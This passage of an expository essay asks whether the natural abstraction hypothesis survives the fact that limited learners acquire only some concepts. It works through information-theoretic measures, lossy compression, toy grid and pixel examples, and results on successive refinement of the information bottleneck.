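# Bounded capacity and partial learning as explanations for divergent representations

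## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim about limited learners?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that many different learners studying the same environment will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. A learner is any system that forms a model of its environment from data, such as a person, a crow or a neural network. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend), has worked on the idea since about 2020. The idea matters to alignment because an AI system that shares its users' concepts should be easier to interpret and instruct.

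Some evidence suggests that different learners converge on similar abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard to explain unless they had already sorted out most of the candidate meanings. They also note that engineers have successfully merged separately trained neural networks. But Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, an exposition and critique of Wentworth's work, call the evidence from machine learning mixed because image networks often develop similar internal features, while some features appear in one network and not in others.

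Learners' representations may differ because the learners have limited capacity or data. A small network, or a large one trained on little data, may learn only some of the available concepts, and two learners that learn different subsets will differ even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. How much of the difference between learners this can explain depends on what the hypothesis claims.

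### The wording and its two hedges

Wentworth usually states the hypothesis in two parts. The first, about the world, is that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and these small summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. The second, about learners, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures" will come to reason with "approximately the same high-level abstract objects/concepts", in the version that the LessWrong reference page *Natural Abstraction* takes from Wentworth's post "Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis".

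The hypothesis covers "a wide variety" of learners rather than every learner, so one learner with odd concepts is no counterexample. Nobody has settled which learners belong to the variety. Chan, Lang and Jenner give Wentworth's working answer as "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which roughly means systems of many interacting parts that were improved step by step, as brains were by evolution and neural networks are by training. "Approximately" allows small differences between learners' concepts, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how small. Wentworth also uses "approximately" and "a wide range" in a short summary on the website of the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, and Wentworth and Lorell were still using both qualifications in 2025.

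The word "approximately" is ambiguous in a way that matters for limited learners. It could apply to each concept, so that one learner's "tree" is nearly the same as another's. Or it could apply to the whole set of concepts, so that one learner has most of the concepts the other has. The sentence leaves open whether a learner may lack a concept altogether, so we have to look for an answer in the reasoning behind it.

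### Abstraction as discarded information

In this literature, abstracting means throwing information away. Wentworth's *Anatomy of a Gear* uses the example of a metal gear turning in a gearbox. Each of the gear's n atoms has a velocity in three dimensions, so describing their motion fully takes 3n numbers. The motion of the atoms in one small patch reveals almost nothing about the far side of the gear or the next gear along, because atomic vibrations are correlated only over short distances. The patch's average motion is the exception, because it gives an estimate of how fast the whole gear rotates. The rotation speed constrains the motion of every other patch and of the gears that mesh with it, so this one number can replace the 3n numbers when predicting what happens elsewhere in the gearbox.

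"Far away" can refer to more than distance in space. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles can ignore the details of the first stretch when working out the route within Los Angeles, except for the choice of highway and the rough arrival time. A good summary answers a broad range of questions for its size, but it doesn't answer every question. Rotation speed, for example, doesn't help predict the sound a piece of metal makes when struck, because that sound depends on the vibrations of the metal's small parts.

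Different learners should keep similar summaries because most of them face similar prediction problems. In an example from Chan, Lang and Jenner, a mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise swamps those small effects before they could make any predictable difference to the mouse. The cat's position and direction do make a difference, and they would also matter to an animal with very different aims.

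The argument for the natural abstraction hypothesis takes limited capacity as a premise. Capacity means how much a learner can store and compute, given its size, memory, data and training time. Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a simulation of every molecule would not need abstractions, because it could carry all the detail from one place to another. Real systems have far less capacity, so those that predict well have to use summaries. These limits are therefore the reason to expect learners to share concepts, though they are also a reason to expect that no learner will have all of the shared concepts.

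### Four claims about universality

Chan, Lang and Jenner divide the part of the hypothesis that concerns learners into four claims. The first, the subset claim, is that a large class of learners each acquire some part of the same relatively small body of information. One learner may track a gear's rotation speed and mass, and another its temperature, but none of them tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside the gear. In principle, every learner might instead discard a different part of the available information. For example, people treat a computer chip as a logical circuit, but some other system might summarise the same chip in a wholly unrelated way.

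The second claim, discreteness, is that most learners use concepts from a roughly discrete set, such as the gear's rotation speed ω and its temperature T, and don't use the blends in between. Even a small body of information could contain endlessly many such blends. A learner might track only the combination ω^α · T^β, for example, and varying the exponents α and β gives a continuous range of possible concepts, each preserving slightly different information. A learner's values and environment may make a slightly different abstraction best for that learner, so the edges of natural abstractions will blur a little, but not enough for one to run into the next.

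Both claims could be true of two learners that share no concepts. If there were ten natural abstractions, one learner could have five and the other the remaining five, and each would still have a subset of the same discrete set. Chan, Lang and Jenner address this gap by claiming that general-purpose systems, such as people or a future AI of comparable breadth, can in principle learn all the natural abstractions. Their example is a person who has never seen snow and so has no concept of it, but who would form the concept after seeing very few examples.

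According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, humans and machine-learning models both belong to the large class of learners that use natural abstractions. There may still be many natural abstractions that people do not use, and a few that a human brain could not hold even after encountering the thing they describe.

Partial learning is part of the hypothesis as its defenders hold it, and does not seem to be a patch added after researchers noticed how much networks differ. Wentworth's 2020 argument already starts from learners that cannot carry every detail. Chan, Lang and Jenner, who discussed their account with Wentworth before publishing it, include subsets in the first of the four claims and argue that learners need to abstract because they are much smaller than the universe.

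The allowance for limited learners may be too generous, even if it was part of the original hypothesis. In the snow case, it can be checked by showing the person some snow. The learnability claim makes that check informative, but it covers only general-purpose learners. It makes no prediction about a small network that can only sort photographs, so only the subset claim applies there.

### Measuring what two learners share

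Comparing learners precisely requires four quantities from information theory, all measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Suppose a gear spends a quarter of its time at each of four speeds: stopped, slow, medium and fast. One learner tracks all four speeds. Another tracks only whether the speed is low (stopped or slow) or high (medium or fast).

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a quantity before we observe it. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p), and entropy is the average surprise over all outcomes. The four equally likely speeds have an entropy of 2 bits, the same as two coin tosses, and the two-way summary has an entropy of 1 bit.

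Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one quantity after someone has learned another. Given "lower half", the gear may still be stopped or slow, so 1 bit of uncertainty about the exact speed remains. The conditional entropy of the half given the exact speed is zero, because anyone who knows the speed knows which half it is in. When a weaker learner's representation has zero conditional entropy given a stronger learner's, everything the weaker learner represents can be computed from what the stronger one represents, and the two learners are nested.

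Mutual information is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, whichever quantity is known first. One therefore cannot tell from mutual information alone which of two learners has the finer concept.

Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average extra surprise for a learner that expects one set of probabilities when another set, for the same outcomes, is correct. A third learner might distinguish all four speeds but expect the gear to be stopped half the time, slow a quarter of the time, and medium and fast an eighth of the time each. Its surprise at the four outcomes would be 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. Because the outcomes are equally common, its average surprise would be 2.25 bits, compared with 2 bits for a learner with the correct probabilities, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. This is the simplest case of a predictive gap, which is how much worse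 one learner predicts the same observations than another.

Wentworth and Lorell use conditional entropy to measure how closely one learner's concept determines another's, and Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how closely a model meets the conditions of their formal theory of natural abstractions.

### Five kinds of divergence

"These two learners have different representations" can describe at least five situations, and they bear on the hypothesis in different ways.

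In the simplest case, one learner lacks a concept that the other has. It may have no concept of "snow", for example, or it may track only the gear's speed while the other learner also tracks its temperature. The subset claim allows this outright. Under the learnability claim, a general-purpose learner that lacks a concept should be able to acquire it once it becomes relevant, unless the concept is too complex for that learner to hold.

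A learner may instead have a coarser concept, as the learner with two speed categories does compared with the learner with four. Similarly, someone may have the single concept "snow" where a skier separates powder from slush. The hypothesis seems to permit this too, since the coarse learner has part of the information that the fine learner has. But a learner could divide the gear's speeds at many different points. One might distinguish only "stopped" from "moving", which is a coarsening of the four speeds, just as "lower half or upper half" is. These two coarse concepts are not nested, because neither determines the other. Someone who knows the half still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty about whether the gear is moving, and someone who knows whether it is moving has about 0.69 bits of uncertainty about the half. If limited learners could divide the speeds anywhere, their coarse concepts would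 form the kind of continuous range that discreteness excludes. Coarseness is therefore compatible with the hypothesis only if there are few possible dividing points and learners share them.

That leads to learners with close but different concepts, such as two combinations of speed and temperature with slightly different exponents. *Natural Abstractions* allows only a little of this. Image recognition provides a possible real example. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay defending a weaker rival to the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes how standard classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but confidently classify an apple as a toaster once someone adds a faint, carefully chosen disturbance that people barely notice. The essay draws on experiments by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once.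 The changes needed to fool these classifiers were recognisable to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered to pass as a mountain, for instance, it gained a dark contour, and the white of the cloud became snow.

The standard classifier's concept of "apple" matches the human one on the pictures it was likely to be given and departs from it elsewhere, so it would be a stretch to say that it lacks the concept. The difference is tiny over everyday photographs and very large over deliberately altered ones. The essay attributes the human-like result to a constraint on the architecture, in effect a requirement of consistency across scales, and concludes that convergence depends on the design of the learner as well as on the world. The result also fits a reply that a defender of the hypothesis could make, that the standard classifier is a poor learner that more varied training would correct.

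A learner can also lack a concept because it has too much capacity rather than too little. *Alignment By Default* gives the example of a physical model that follows every molecule in a forest. The model contains all the facts about the trees and can predict anything that happens to them, but nothing in it picks out which molecules make up a tree. It doesn't need a concept of a tree because it can track all the molecules. In many neural networks, by contrast, a single neuron or a simple combination of a few responds to trees. The hypothesis is compatible with a missing concept in a learner that can carry all the detail. A small learner that predicted forests well without any summary of a tree would be much harder to reconcile with the hypothesis.

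The information measures don't capture this fourth difference. Given the complete simulation, the conditional entropy of "where the trees are" is zero, just as it would be given a list of trees. Conditional entropy depends on whether the answer is determined, not on how much work it takes to extract. Cryptographers rely on this distinction when they use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, although the output fully determines the input. Two learners can therefore count as nested under these measures even when one has no usable version of the other's concept.

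Finally, one learner may be wrong. The learner that expects a mostly stationary gear has the same four categories as the better-informed learner but is mistaken about how often each occurs. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, because the two still share the same concepts. Deeper errors produce concepts that correspond to nothing, such as phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. Such concepts fall outside the shared set. The hypothesis allows for a few of them, since it concerns most learners and not all, but they would be a problem for it if they were common among learners that predict well. Wentworth and Lorell set this problem aside by assuming that their two agents make the same predictions about the relevant observations. That assumption is reasonable for a theorem about translation between concepts, but it excludes many of the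 weaker learners whose differences it is most tempting to excuse as the result of limited capacity.

### The missing concept as an all-purpose excuse

In practice these situations are hard to tell apart, and a missing concept is by far the easiest diagnosis to reconcile with the hypothesis. Suppose a researcher finds a concept in one network that she cannot find in another. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that the second network was too small, had too little data, or received inputs that did not show the relevant feature of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects to the last answer, arguing that for any concept, one could build a system with senses too poor to form it.

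Even a drastic failure to translate human concepts into an AI's internal terms may not count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* imagines an AI for which nobody can produce a faithful translation, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. But a system that cannot fit the translation has too little capacity, and under the subset claim such a learner may lack the concept. If the hypothesis always permits a missing concept, it is unclear what would count against it.

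## Why does limited capacity make two learners keep different information?

Limited capacity can explain only the kinds of difference it would produce. When a learner cannot store everything, what it can leave out with the least harm depends on how it uses what it keeps. Two learners that use information differently may therefore keep different information about the same world, even if each does as well as its capacity allows.

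### Lossless and lossy summaries

Lossless compression, as in a zip file, shortens a description while letting the reader rebuild the original exactly. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, permanently discards some of the original.

Suppose a gear is stopped half the time, slow a quarter of the time, medium an eighth of the time and fast an eighth of the time. If we record 0 for stopped, 10 for slow, 110 for medium and 111 for fast, each observation takes 1.75 bits on average. No lossless code can do better, because the entropy of the speed is 1.75 bits. The code depends only on how often each speed occurs, so it is the best one for anyone who wants a complete log, whatever they plan to do with it.

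If the log has room for only one digit per observation, it has to merge some of the speeds. A mechanic deciding whether it is safe to reach into the gearbox should record "stopped" or "moving". An engineer worried about overheating should record "fast" or "not fast". Neither has made a mistake, and more data about the gear would not lead them to record the same distinction.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that even the short summary of what matters far away might be too long for the learner. The learner would then need a lossy summary, and the commenter pointed out that the best lossy summary depends on the learner's goals, whereas the best lossless one doesn't. Concepts compressed this way may therefore be less unique than the hypothesis implies.

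Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, supports the premise. It gives the smallest number of bits that will keep the average error below a chosen level, but someone must first define what counts as an error. *Optimal compression in human concept learning* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2024) makes this choice explicit in a model of how people sort objects into categories. One parameter sets how much attention goes to an object's visible features and how much to predicting its label. A second sets how much reducing errors matters relative to storing fewer bits. The model puts every object under a single concept when errors don't matter at all, and gives each object its own concept when they matter far more than storage. Attention matters between these extremes, where the learner has room for only some distinctions and has to choose among them.

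People seem to be in that middle region, at least in the laboratory. Imel and Zaslavsky fitted their model to a classic experiment in which people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships that differed in tail, wings, nose and porthole. The best version accounted for 93% of the variation in people's answers, and both its parameters were far from their extremes. Each of the four features had only two values, so the task was much simpler than learning the concept of a tree.

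Lossy compression doesn't require a separate summary for every goal, though. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Bloem-Reddy and colleagues work out how many bits guarantee good performance on every prediction task that ignores the same changes to the input. For example, one summary can leave out whether a photograph is mirrored and still serve every task that ignores mirroring. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could say that most goals in the physical world ignore the same details, since noise wipes out those details for all of them. That defence works for learners with enough bits for the shared summary, but the objection is about learners with fewer.

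### Three features competing for room

Suppose the environment has three uncorrelated features, with variances of 4, 3 and 1. A learner has room for k of them and has to guess the average value for each of the others. The expected loss from leaving a feature out is its variance multiplied by a weight for how much errors in that feature matter to the learner. The learner does best by keeping the k features with the largest products of variance and weight.

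Learner A gives all three features a weight of 1. Learner B gives the second feature a weight of 2. Learner C gives the third feature a weight of 5, and learner D gives the first a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 4. All other weights are 1.

| Learner | Weight × variance | Keeps with room for one | Keeps with room for two | Keeps with room for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3, 1 | first | first, second | all |
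| B | 4, 6, 1 | second | first, second | all |
| C | 4, 3, 5 | third | first, third | all |
| D | 8, 3, 4 | first | first, third | all |

When A and B have room for only one feature, they keep different ones. When they have room for two, they keep the same two, although their weights differ as much as before. C's priorities are further from A's, so A and C still differ by one feature when they have room for two, and they agree only when they can keep all three.

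This suggests that if learners differ because their capacity is limited, their differences should shrink as their capacity grows. Learner D shows that the differences need not shrink steadily. D agrees with A when both have room for one feature, disagrees when they have room for two, and agrees again at three. In this example, agreement is guaranteed only once both learners have room for every feature that either gives any weight.

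A learner that gave the third feature no weight would gain nothing from storing it, however much room it had. So extra capacity removes differences that come from priority, but it doesn't necessarily remove the difference between a learner that has some use for a feature and one that has none.

The example also favors the hypothesis by keeping the features uncorrelated, so each learner keeps whole features and two learners either share a feature or don't. Suppose instead that two features have variances of 4 and 3 and a covariance of 1, and that the learner can store any one sum of multiples of them. With equal weights, the best sum to store is the first feature plus 0.62 times the second. If the weight on the second feature rises to 1.1, the best multiple becomes 0.76, and at a weight of 2 it is 2.73. Slightly different priorities now produce slightly different concepts, giving the continuous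 range that discreteness rules out. Once the learners can store two numbers, the difference disappears, because each can recover both features.

Whether limited learners choose from a discrete set of options or a continuous range therefore depends on the structure of the environment. Wentworth answered the objection with a claim about that structure.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agreed that needs influence which concepts a learner uses. In another reply under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he compared indifference to a lack of data, since an alien that observed the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that had never observed the Earth. But he expected the set of available concepts to be roughly discrete and not to depend on anyone's values, which would affect only the learner's choice of concepts from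 that set.

His evidence was that people can learn a word from few examples, and he and Lorell later made the same argument about babies. This is decent evidence about people, who have similar brains and needs, but weaker evidence about learners with very different capacities.

Wentworth also discussed summaries that are too large to store. The DNA pattern shared by many similar trees could be a natural abstraction, because it predicts things about distant trees. But if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, much of that tree's genetic sequence would predict nothing far away. No human brain can hold the whole shared pattern, but people can recognise that it exists, work out what they could predict from it and plan how to estimate it. Wentworth calls this having a pointer to the summary.

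So a brain that is too small for a concept can store a pointer to it instead of a distorted version. This works best for learners that can look up the details when they need them, as people do with sequencing machines and databases. A small image classifier can't do this, so it loses whatever it fails to store. The commenter who raised the objection later called the DNA example intuitively compelling, but wondered about concepts so large that a learner could not store even the pointer, and about concepts whose consequences are too interconnected to reason about separately.

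The reply didn't answer another question in the original objection, about how the amount of relevant information a learner can capture grows as it gets more bits. The amount might grow smoothly or jump at certain sizes. John Maxwell, another commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, expected diminishing returns after some point, but not necessarily a sharp bend. A learner with enough room for the ideal gas law could still predict a little better by also tracking the air currents in the box. Without a sharp bend, no particular capacity separates the natural abstractions from the details.

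A third commenter doubted that concepts were discrete and asked why they would not vary continuously with small changes in a learner's values, algorithms, training and senses. Wentworth answered with a picture of data points in six clusters. He said different clustering methods would draw slightly different boundaries but would find one of a few arrangements: all six clusters, two (top and bottom), three (left, middle and right), or a single blob. He would not expect a continuum from six clusters to one.

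The picture supports discreteness, but it also shows that discreteness does not guarantee that two learners keep any of the same information. Suppose the six clusters are equally full and form a grid of two rows and three columns, so that knowing a point's row reveals nothing about its column. If one learner groups the points into the two rows and another groups them into the three columns, their groupings have zero mutual information. Neither learner could explain its categories in terms of the other's, even though both chose from the same small set of possible groupings.

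### A game with 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique by Alfred Harwood, uses a pixel game to vary capacity and goals separately. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, the player scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half, and the board resets to a random pattern.

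A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly from a lookup table that lists the right action for every case. The table has 72 entries because each of the 36 squares needs one for a white pixel and one for a black pixel. If training penalises long programs, the result might instead be a program with four rules, one for each colour in each half of the board, plus a definition of the halves. This shorter program has formed the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while nothing in the lookup table corresponds to either half.

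Harwood then holds memory fixed and changes the scoring. A second player earns points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the central 4-by-4 square. Under the same pressure to be short, it should form the concepts "rim" and "centre" and not need the halves. Harwood expects this result but did not train any programs, though the result is hard to doubt for a game this simple.

The mutual information between the two players' concepts is zero. Ten of the 18 squares in the top half lie on the rim, and so do ten of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. Learners A and B also have zero mutual information when each has room for one feature, but they come to agree when they get more room. The two players might not agree even with more memory, because each can already score perfectly with a single two-way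 distinction and has no reason to learn the other's.

One reply to Harwood puts both players on the same board, which gives each a reason to learn the other's concepts. To predict where squares will change colour, the first player needs to know that its rival distinguishes the rim from the centre, and the rival needs to know that the first player distinguishes the two halves. In a shared world, other learners' concepts become part of what each learner has to predict. The reply works only if a player has enough spare capacity to model its rival, so it too implies more agreement between larger learners.

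Another defender of the hypothesis accepted that goals and pressures can lead weak learners to different representations, but expected convergence among learners whose goals require broad abilities and who acquire them. A game that a four-rule program can win does not require broad abilities. It is a larger dispute whether the hypothesis still predicts enough with so many conditions attached, but the game shows that a limit on program length can produce a concept while the scoring determines which concept it is.

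### Limits as a pressure and as an excuse

In the case for natural abstractions, limited capacity is supposed to push learners towards these abstractions and also to explain why some learners lack them.

Limits on computation and training data push learners toward natural abstractions. One defender argued in reply to Harwood that a learner could in principle do without them, but might need exponentially more computation, as in a simulation of the world at the quantum level, or exponentially more training data. "Exponentially" means that the amount needed multiplies with each addition to the problem. The 36 pixels can form about 69 billion patterns, so a player that treated every pattern as a separate case, without even dividing the board into pixels, would need a table with billions of entries, and each extra pixel would double its size. On this argument, a learner with limited computation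 and data has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly.

Limited capacity can explain both why a learner has a concept and why it lacks one, if the two explanations apply at different levels of capacity. A learner that could follow all 3n atomic velocities in a gear would not need the rotation speed. If it could follow only a few dozen numbers, it would need the rotation speed and have room for the temperature and mass as well. With room for only one number, it would have to choose among the three. A moderate limit therefore favors learning the full set of concepts, and a severe limit can explain why some are missing.

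For a single gear, the middle range is very wide, because n is extremely large and there are few useful summaries. But nobody can store all the useful summaries of everything, so every real learner is in the lowest range for the world as a whole. The ranges therefore have to apply to one subject at a time. The same person may have plenty of capacity for gears but too little for tree DNA.

A defender who says that a learner must have the concept of a tree because it is too small to simulate every molecule can't then explain the concept's absence just by saying that the learner was too small to have it. How well the learner predicts should decide between the two claims. A small learner that predicts forests well should have the concept. If it predicts them badly, limited capacity remains a possible explanation for the concept's absence.

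The argument from limited computation applies to reasoning that is correct and takes little computation. Limited capacity is also used to excuse differences between learners, but these learners are partly wrong because they lack the capacity to be right about everything. The first argument doesn't establish which errors they will make, or whether the information they keep will consist of whole natural abstractions. The claim that weak learners hold some of the same concepts as strong ones needs separate support, which has to come from the structure of the environment.

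### When different goals favour the same summary

The commenter who raised the lossy-compression objection later studied this question mathematically in *Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures* (2023). In the model, a learner sees the state of the world, sends itself one of a fixed number of messages, and then chooses an action knowing only the message. The number of possible messages is the learner's capacity, and the groups of states that share a message are its concepts. The paper examines when learners with different goals would choose the same grouping, assuming each acts as well as possible on the messages it gets.

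Without further assumptions, two learners need not keep any of the same information. Any grouping of states is the best of its size for at least one goal, namely correctly naming the group that the current state belongs to.

Blackwell's theorem, a classic result in decision theory, states that one summary is at least as useful as another for every possible goal exactly when someone who has the first could produce the second from it, perhaps by adding random noise. Having more bits isn't enough, because a larger summary may still lack information that the other contains. The gear's four exact speeds are at least as useful as "low or high" for every goal. But "low or high" is more useful than "stopped or moving" for some goals and less useful for others.

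Now suppose that every learner's goal depends only on some underlying system, such as the weather, and that the states the learner observes are evidence about that system. The same summary is then best for every goal, provided the learner has enough messages to distinguish all observations that call for different forecasts. *Convergent Preferences* shows that with fewer messages, no single summary of a given size can be best for every goal. This theorem formalizes the lossy-compression objection, since agreement is guaranteed only when there is room for everything relevant.

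Learners with different goals can keep the same information at small capacities when they share a world in which different actions can lead to the same outcomes, and their goals depend only on those outcomes. In one example, a state is a position on a grid with four rows and ten columns, and there are ten outcomes a learner might want. A learner that knows the row can get any outcome with 99% reliability, but a perfectly reliable action is available only in the column that matches the desired outcome. With four messages, a learner does best to record the row, whatever its goal. With five, learners with different goals keep different information, because each does best to use the extra message for a state where it can get its preferred outcome with certainty.

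Learners agree again once they can separate all the states that respond differently. *Convergent Preferences* puts this at 14 messages, but its definitions appear to require 40, since each of the 40 states allows a different combination of outcome and reliable action. Either way, the disagreement is over very little. If all states are equally likely, a learner that cares about only one outcome gets it 99% of the time with four messages and at most 99.1% with more. The learners' groupings are also all finer versions of the original four rows. This is close to the best pattern a defender of natural abstractions could hope for, because the learners agree early on what matters most and disagree later over details.

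In other environments, extra capacity can change which information a learner should keep. One example is a grid of three rows and four columns, in which naming the right row earns 4 points and naming the right column earns 5. A learner with three messages does best by recording the row, which earns 4 points every time. If it recorded columns, it could pick out only three of the four and would average 3.75. With a fourth message, it should switch entirely to columns and earn 5. Two learners with the same goal and environment therefore share no information because one has an extra message. In a similar example with a shared world, one grouping is best for every goal at four messages, and an unrelated grouping is best at five.

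These switches complicate the prediction that differences shrink as capacity grows. The learners in the three-feature example had equal capacity, and they eventually agreed as it increased. The example doesn't cover a small learner compared with a large one. The small learner's best concept may be a stopgap that the large learner doesn't need.

The earlier question of how performance grows with capacity has a partial answer in this model. An extra message always raises the average score until the learner reaches the best possible score, but the gains need not diminish. In one environment the average score is 0 with one message, 8 with two and 21 with three, so the third message adds 13 points while the second adds only 8.

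The hypothesis needs only most learners to agree, not all of them, so *Convergent Preferences* also considers probability distributions over goals that treat interchangeable outcomes evenly. Roughly, if one summary gives access to several separate copies of the outcomes available through another, the first is correspondingly more likely to be the best choice when the other is not. This shows that some abstractions suit more goals than others, which is a much weaker claim than that most learners will settle on a small, discrete set of abstractions.

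The model's states have no parts and no distances between them, so it cannot represent information that matters far away. It also leaves out how much computation a summary takes, which is supposed to create the pressure towards natural abstractions. Adding either to the model could rule out the sudden switches between unrelated concepts. *Convergent Preferences* suggests that it is probably not hard to find conditions under which such switches are unusual, but it doesn't prove that realistic environments meet them.

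## Do weaker learners learn a part of what stronger learners learn?

If limited capacity only leaves gaps in what a learner knows, a stronger learner should have all of a weaker one's concepts and some others. The subset claim doesn't guarantee that the two are nested in this way, since two learners' subsets may have nothing in common. Their concepts are sure to be nested only if they acquire the abstractions in the same order, so that a learner with room for three has the first three and one with room for six has the first six.

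If a small network merely lacks a few concepts, the concepts it does have should also appear in larger networks. Checking for this nesting is therefore a way to test the limited-capacity explanation. The prediction fails in one of the grid worlds in *Convergent Preferences*, where a single extra message makes the best learner switch from recording rows to recording columns. Such switches can also happen in much simpler environments.

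### Points on a line

Suppose a learner sorts numbers into a fixed number of groups and guesses each number as its group's average. Its error is the average squared distance between the guess and the true number. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best two groups split at 1/2, with an error of 1/48, and the best three split at 1/3 and 2/3, with an error of 1/108. The middle of the three groups straddles 1/2, so a learner with three groups can't always tell which half a number is in. A third of the numbers fall in that group, each leaving 1 bit of uncertainty about the half, so the conditional entropy of the half given the group is 1/3 of a bit. The two learners have the same data and goal, and each does as well as its capacity allows, but the learner with three groups doesn't learn everything that the learner with two groups does.

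A learner could force nesting by keeping its first two groups and splitting one of them. This would give it one half and two quarters, with an error of 5/384, about 41% higher than that of the best three groups. With four groups, nesting adds no error, because the best four groups are quarters and each half consists of two quarters. In general, when numbers are spread evenly, the best k groups nest inside the best n groups only if n is a multiple of k.

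Now suppose there are only four possible numbers, 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, all equally common. The best two groups are the left pair and the right pair. A learner with a third group should split one of the pairs, and splitting either one reduces the error equally. Two learners with three groups each may therefore split different pairs. If they do, knowing which group one learner puts a number in leaves, on average, half a bit of uncertainty about the other's group, so neither grouping is nested in the other. The two groupings share 1 bit, which is the distinction between left and right that a learner with two groups would have made. A learner with four groups can reproduce all of these groupings.

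The groupings of the four points form a tree, so extra capacity splits existing groups without moving their boundaries. The partial-learning explanation depends on this structure, which arises here because the gaps between points differ greatly in size. Separate clusters aren't enough to produce it, as the rows and columns of Wentworth's six clusters showed.

A large enough gap in capacity makes nesting almost automatic, even without a tree. If the stronger learner divides the evenly spread numbers into 101 equal groups, only one group straddles 1/2, and the conditional entropy of the half given the group falls to about 0.01 bits. It would be no larger if the weaker learner had put its boundary at an arbitrary point such as 0.37. A learner that keeps nearly all the information can reproduce nearly any concept of a weak learner, natural or not. Finding that a huge network contains all of a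 tiny one's concepts is therefore poor evidence for natural abstractions. Comparisons between learners of similar capacity are more informative, as are tests of whether the stronger learner uses the weaker one's concept as a unit.

### Successive refinement of information

Information theorists call this problem successive refinement. An encoder sends a short message, which one receiver uses to build a rough copy of some data. The encoder then sends an extra message, and a second receiver uses both to build a better copy. *An Information-Theoretic Justification for Model Pruning* (2021) explains that reusing the first message is usually less efficient than writing a new one for the second receiver. When reusing it is just as efficient, the data and the measure of error are called "successively refinable". The notion goes back to Koshelev in 1980 and to Equitz and Cover in 1991.

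Let X be the world, T₁ the best coarse summary and T₂ the best fine one. Refinement adds no overhead when X, T₂ and T₁ form a Markov chain, written X − T₂ − T₁. This means that someone who has the fine summary can produce the coarse one without looking at the world again, perhaps by adding random noise. This is the relation in Blackwell's theorem, and it is slightly looser than nesting as defined here because it allows the noise.

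The same environment can produce learners that nest or learners that don't, depending on whether their concepts are graded or have sharp edges. Suppose the numbers follow a bell curve. The best two groups split at the mean, and the best three include a middle group around the mean, so sharp groups don't nest, just as they didn't for evenly spread numbers. But if a summary can be a noisy reading of the number, the best coarse summary is a noisier version of the best fine one, and a learner can refine one into the other without wasting capacity.

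Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023), in *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, studied a version closer to learning. In the information bottleneck, a learner observes X and tries to predict another variable, Y. It chooses a summary T that has as much mutual information with Y as possible, while T's mutual information with X stays below a limit λ, the learner's capacity in bits. They asked whether the best summary at a low limit nests in the best summary at a higher one, for the same X and Y.

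A weaker learner always learns a part of what a stronger one learns if X and Y are jointly Gaussian, or if each has only two possible values. It also does if X fully determines Y, but the summaries in that proof are only copies of Y with different amounts of noise. Charvin and colleagues don't know whether the same is true of more informative solutions.

For other cases they found a geometric test for nesting. Each value of a summary corresponds to a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the possible values of X. If a coarse summary nests in a fine one, every belief from the coarse summary is a weighted average of beliefs from the fine one. The reverse also holds under a mild technical assumption. For example, someone told that a gear's speed is "low" thinks it equally likely to be stopped or slow, and that belief is the average of the two beliefs that the exact speeds would produce.

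Charvin and colleagues then generated random problems in which X and Y had three possible values each, and exact nesting often failed. In most examples, it failed while the finer summary had only two distinct values, because the beliefs attached to those values changed as capacity grew. Nesting often returned as capacity grew further after the summary gained a third value, because three beliefs can be averaged in more ways than two.

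The failures were small, though. The information that only the coarse summary had was typically ten to a hundred times less than the total information the summaries processed. This is encouraging for partial learning, especially since these random problems had no tree built into them. But the evidence comes from toy problems with a handful of possible values, and the grid worlds show that it is possible to construct an environment in which the loss is total. Charvin and colleagues compare such losses to teaching, where advanced students sometimes have to unlearn a simplification that served them well as beginners.

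In these problems, both summaries serve the same goal. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) considers summaries with different goals. If the world consists of two independent parts, and one learner needs the first part while the other needs the second, their best summaries never nest. But the best summaries did nest when the two targets were different noisy signals of the same coin toss, or the same Gaussian quantity with different amounts of noise added. So summaries with different goals can nest if the goals depend on the same underlying thing, which they usually do according to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

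### Learning a hierarchy level by level

These theorems describe the best summary at each capacity, but actual networks learn their concepts through training. Two models explain why training might go through stages that all learners share.

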